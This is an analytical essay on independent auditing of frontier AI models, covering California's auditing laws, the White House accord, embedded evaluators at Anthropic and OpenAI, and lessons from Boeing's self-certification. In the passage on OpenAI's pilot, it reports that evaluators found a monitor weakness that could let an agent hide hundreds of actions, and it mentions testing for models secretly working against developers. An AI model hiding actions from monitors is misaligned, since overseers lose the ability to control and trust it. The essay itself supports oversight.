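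Under a clause on lawsuits, if someone sues over harm caused by a model, the fact that the company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That gives companies a reason to buy a voluntary audit, and perhaps to look for an auditor who will find little.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, the software industry's trade association, objected to California creating its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws.

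Newsom then ordered officials to move faster, and they must now publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives two dates for opening the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The December date fits better with Mondaq's statement that the order brought deadlines forward by about a year.

On 18 November California published recommendations that would make independent testing compulsory for AI companies. The testing would take place during training, development and deployment, against standards set by the state, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would license auditors and could revoke their licences. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would also consider assigning auditors to companies.

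None of this is law. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An annual audit suits a company's procedures better than its models, because the company may release several new versions between audits.

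### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. They agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether their systems work as the designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. This test is narrow, because a model that helps with hacking could pass if its designers never tried to prevent it.

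According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, the accord also does not specify who pays the auditors, how much access they get or to whom they report. By late November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The most visible results so far are the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose chief executives had promised more than two weeks before the signing to bring them in.

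### Evaluators with a desk at the company

An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company and can study a model while it is still in training or internal use. Outside testers usually see a model only shortly before launch, which was one of the worries the UK AISI directors raised in their letter to Andy Burnham.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun this work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the team's six members have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of a model's design, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

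Most outside evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, with only METR at the top. At the lowest level, evaluators such as SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. But it uses Accenture, a consulting firm that has been its business partner since 2025. Accenture is too large to depend on one partner, though it has an interest in staying on good terms with Anthropic.

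OpenAI first tried a smaller version. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, one of which could have let an agent hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones affecting its live safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public summary didn't show where the company had removed material.

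This was a good result for two people working for three weeks. It is also evidence that the company's own staff had missed important faults in a system they relied on.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which it lists in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so its job is closer to consultancy than to audit.

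Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers' intentions. It is sending six people for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). That is about 88 person-weeks on one question, compared with the six person-weeks that the simple workload model allowed for testing one AI model in one risk area.

Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the programme looks much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, praises the choice of partners but agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so publicly. It can also explain how any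 redactions affect its conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not do in the summer.

Evaluators also need employees to talk to them freely. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed that. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they say. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues.

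### Speed, expertise and capacity

Private evaluators can start quickly. METR's team was working inside Anthropic about five weeks after Dario Amodei promised outsiders this kind of access. By contrast, California's register is at least five months away, and Congress had still not settled CAISI's budget for the year that had already begun.

Private auditors can also hire more easily, because the federal pay scale doesn't apply to them. If each audit brings in a fee, their income rises with the number of models, while CAISI's appropriation has not risen since fiscal 2024. Competing firms might try different methods and find faults that a single institute would miss.

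The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Trust but Verify* (2026) gives a related reason for dividing the work. Developers hold much of the technical expertise, so California's earlier AI law, SB 53, lets them design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. In the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, someone who helped develop the IVO model at Fathom argues that officials otherwise depend almost entirely on what developers choose to tell them.

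The capacity argument is the weakest for now. Few firms can do this work, and METR appears in both companies' programmes. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. If auditors hire from the same small group as UK AISI and CAISI, they will take some of their new capacity from those public institutes.

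Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares METR's role with that of the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell notes that banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of established practice. Bank examiners also work for a regulator, so the bank can't dismiss them.

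### When the client chooses the auditor

An AI company can limit an evaluator's access or stop working with it. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. The pressure would probably grow with competition. If five licensed firms offered the same audit, a developer could pick the one that asked the fewest questions, which would give the others a reason to ask fewer.

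There is good evidence from pollution auditing that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired the private auditors who measured their pollution. Economists led by Esther Duflo worked with the state regulator to try a different arrangement at randomly chosen factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

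This supports California's idea of having the state assign auditors. The effect might be smaller in AI, because two competent teams may disagree about whether a model was being deceptive, whereas an inspector can check a pollution reading by measuring the chimney's emissions again. Random assignment also requires a reasonable number of audit firms to choose from.

Another of California's recommendations, a surcharge on audit fees to fund a public computing service called CalCompute, is less convincing. If audits stayed voluntary, the surcharge would give companies a reason to buy fewer or cheaper ones. A levy on every large developer would raise the money without that effect.

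### How Boeing came to approve its own work

American aviation officials have delegated approval work to private engineers for decades because they could never employ enough specialists. Boeing paid the engineers who did this work at the company, but they once answered to the FAA. In 2009 the FAA gave Boeing a broader authorisation that let its managers choose and supervise these engineers.

The 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and made it about four times as powerful, but the software still relied on one sensor at a time. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn didn't know about the change and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. After two of the planes crashed, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those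 officials.

The engineers inside Boeing were badly placed to object. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

Congress tightened the system in 2020. The FAA must now approve each engineer who acts on its behalf and assign them an adviser at the agency, and it can fine a company that interferes with their work. Before the FAA delegates approval of a new safety-critical feature, its own staff must check the assumptions about how pilots will react. In 2019, the FAA had also taken back from Boeing the job of issuing the final certificate for each new 737 MAX, and it returned part of that job only in 2025.

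Several of these safeguards would suit AI auditing. A developer should have to tell its auditor about every significant change it makes to a model after a test, since the later version can be much more capable than the one tested. When a model first shows a new dangerous ability, government testers should examine it before leaving such tests to private firms. Individual evaluators need a protected way to tell officials when they are put under pressure. Regulators should also be able to bar an auditor from one kind of work, because a regulator with only a few qualified firms may hesitate to revoke a whole licence.

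Boeing's reviewers were Boeing employees, so they were more like a developer's own safety team than like METR. An outside auditor can refuse a client more easily than an engineer can refuse a manager. But if an AI institute stopped running its own tests, it could easily have the same trouble the FAA had in understanding what it had delegated.

### What is left for government testers

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, said in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* that government evaluators have an "unclear mission" if the largest companies are also setting up their own evaluation systems or hiring outside evaluators. He asked what role government testing then plays.

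One good answer is for an institute to test the auditors. It could keep a private set of reference tasks and have every auditor run some of them on each model. Without a common reference, two audits would be hard to compare, as the international network found in its first joint exercise. The institute could also hide a known fault in a model and see which auditors find it.

The institute should also repeat some audits without warning. Suppose the Great American AI Act draft covered six companies, each audited twice a year, and CAISI repeated a random quarter of the audits. An auditor that did four of the 12 would have about a 75% chance of having at least one repeated. CAISI would need a legal right of access to do this, because under today's voluntary agreements a developer could refuse the most important check.

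Some tests should stay with government. Private auditors can't normally compare a model's advice with secret knowledge about weapons, and few governments would want to share that knowledge with several competing firms. The developer of an open-weight Chinese model may not hire an American auditor, so CAISI would still have to test such models itself.

Accreditation is the most powerful of these jobs and the easiest to abuse. An administration that can stop CAISI from publishing could also license a friendly auditor or remove a strict one. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring CAISI to publish its reasons for each decision and giving auditors a right of appeal. Congress should also require CAISI to keep testing models, since staff who only read auditors' reports will find it harder to recognise a bad one.

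The simple workload model gives a rough estimate of 52 staff for an institute that covers 60 AI models a year by itself. If private auditors did the routine testing, and the institute renewed the reference tests and repeated one audit in five, it would need about 20, plus staff for licensing and classified work. With ten AI models a year, the number would fall only from 18 to 13, because most of the work at that scale is keeping the tests up to date.
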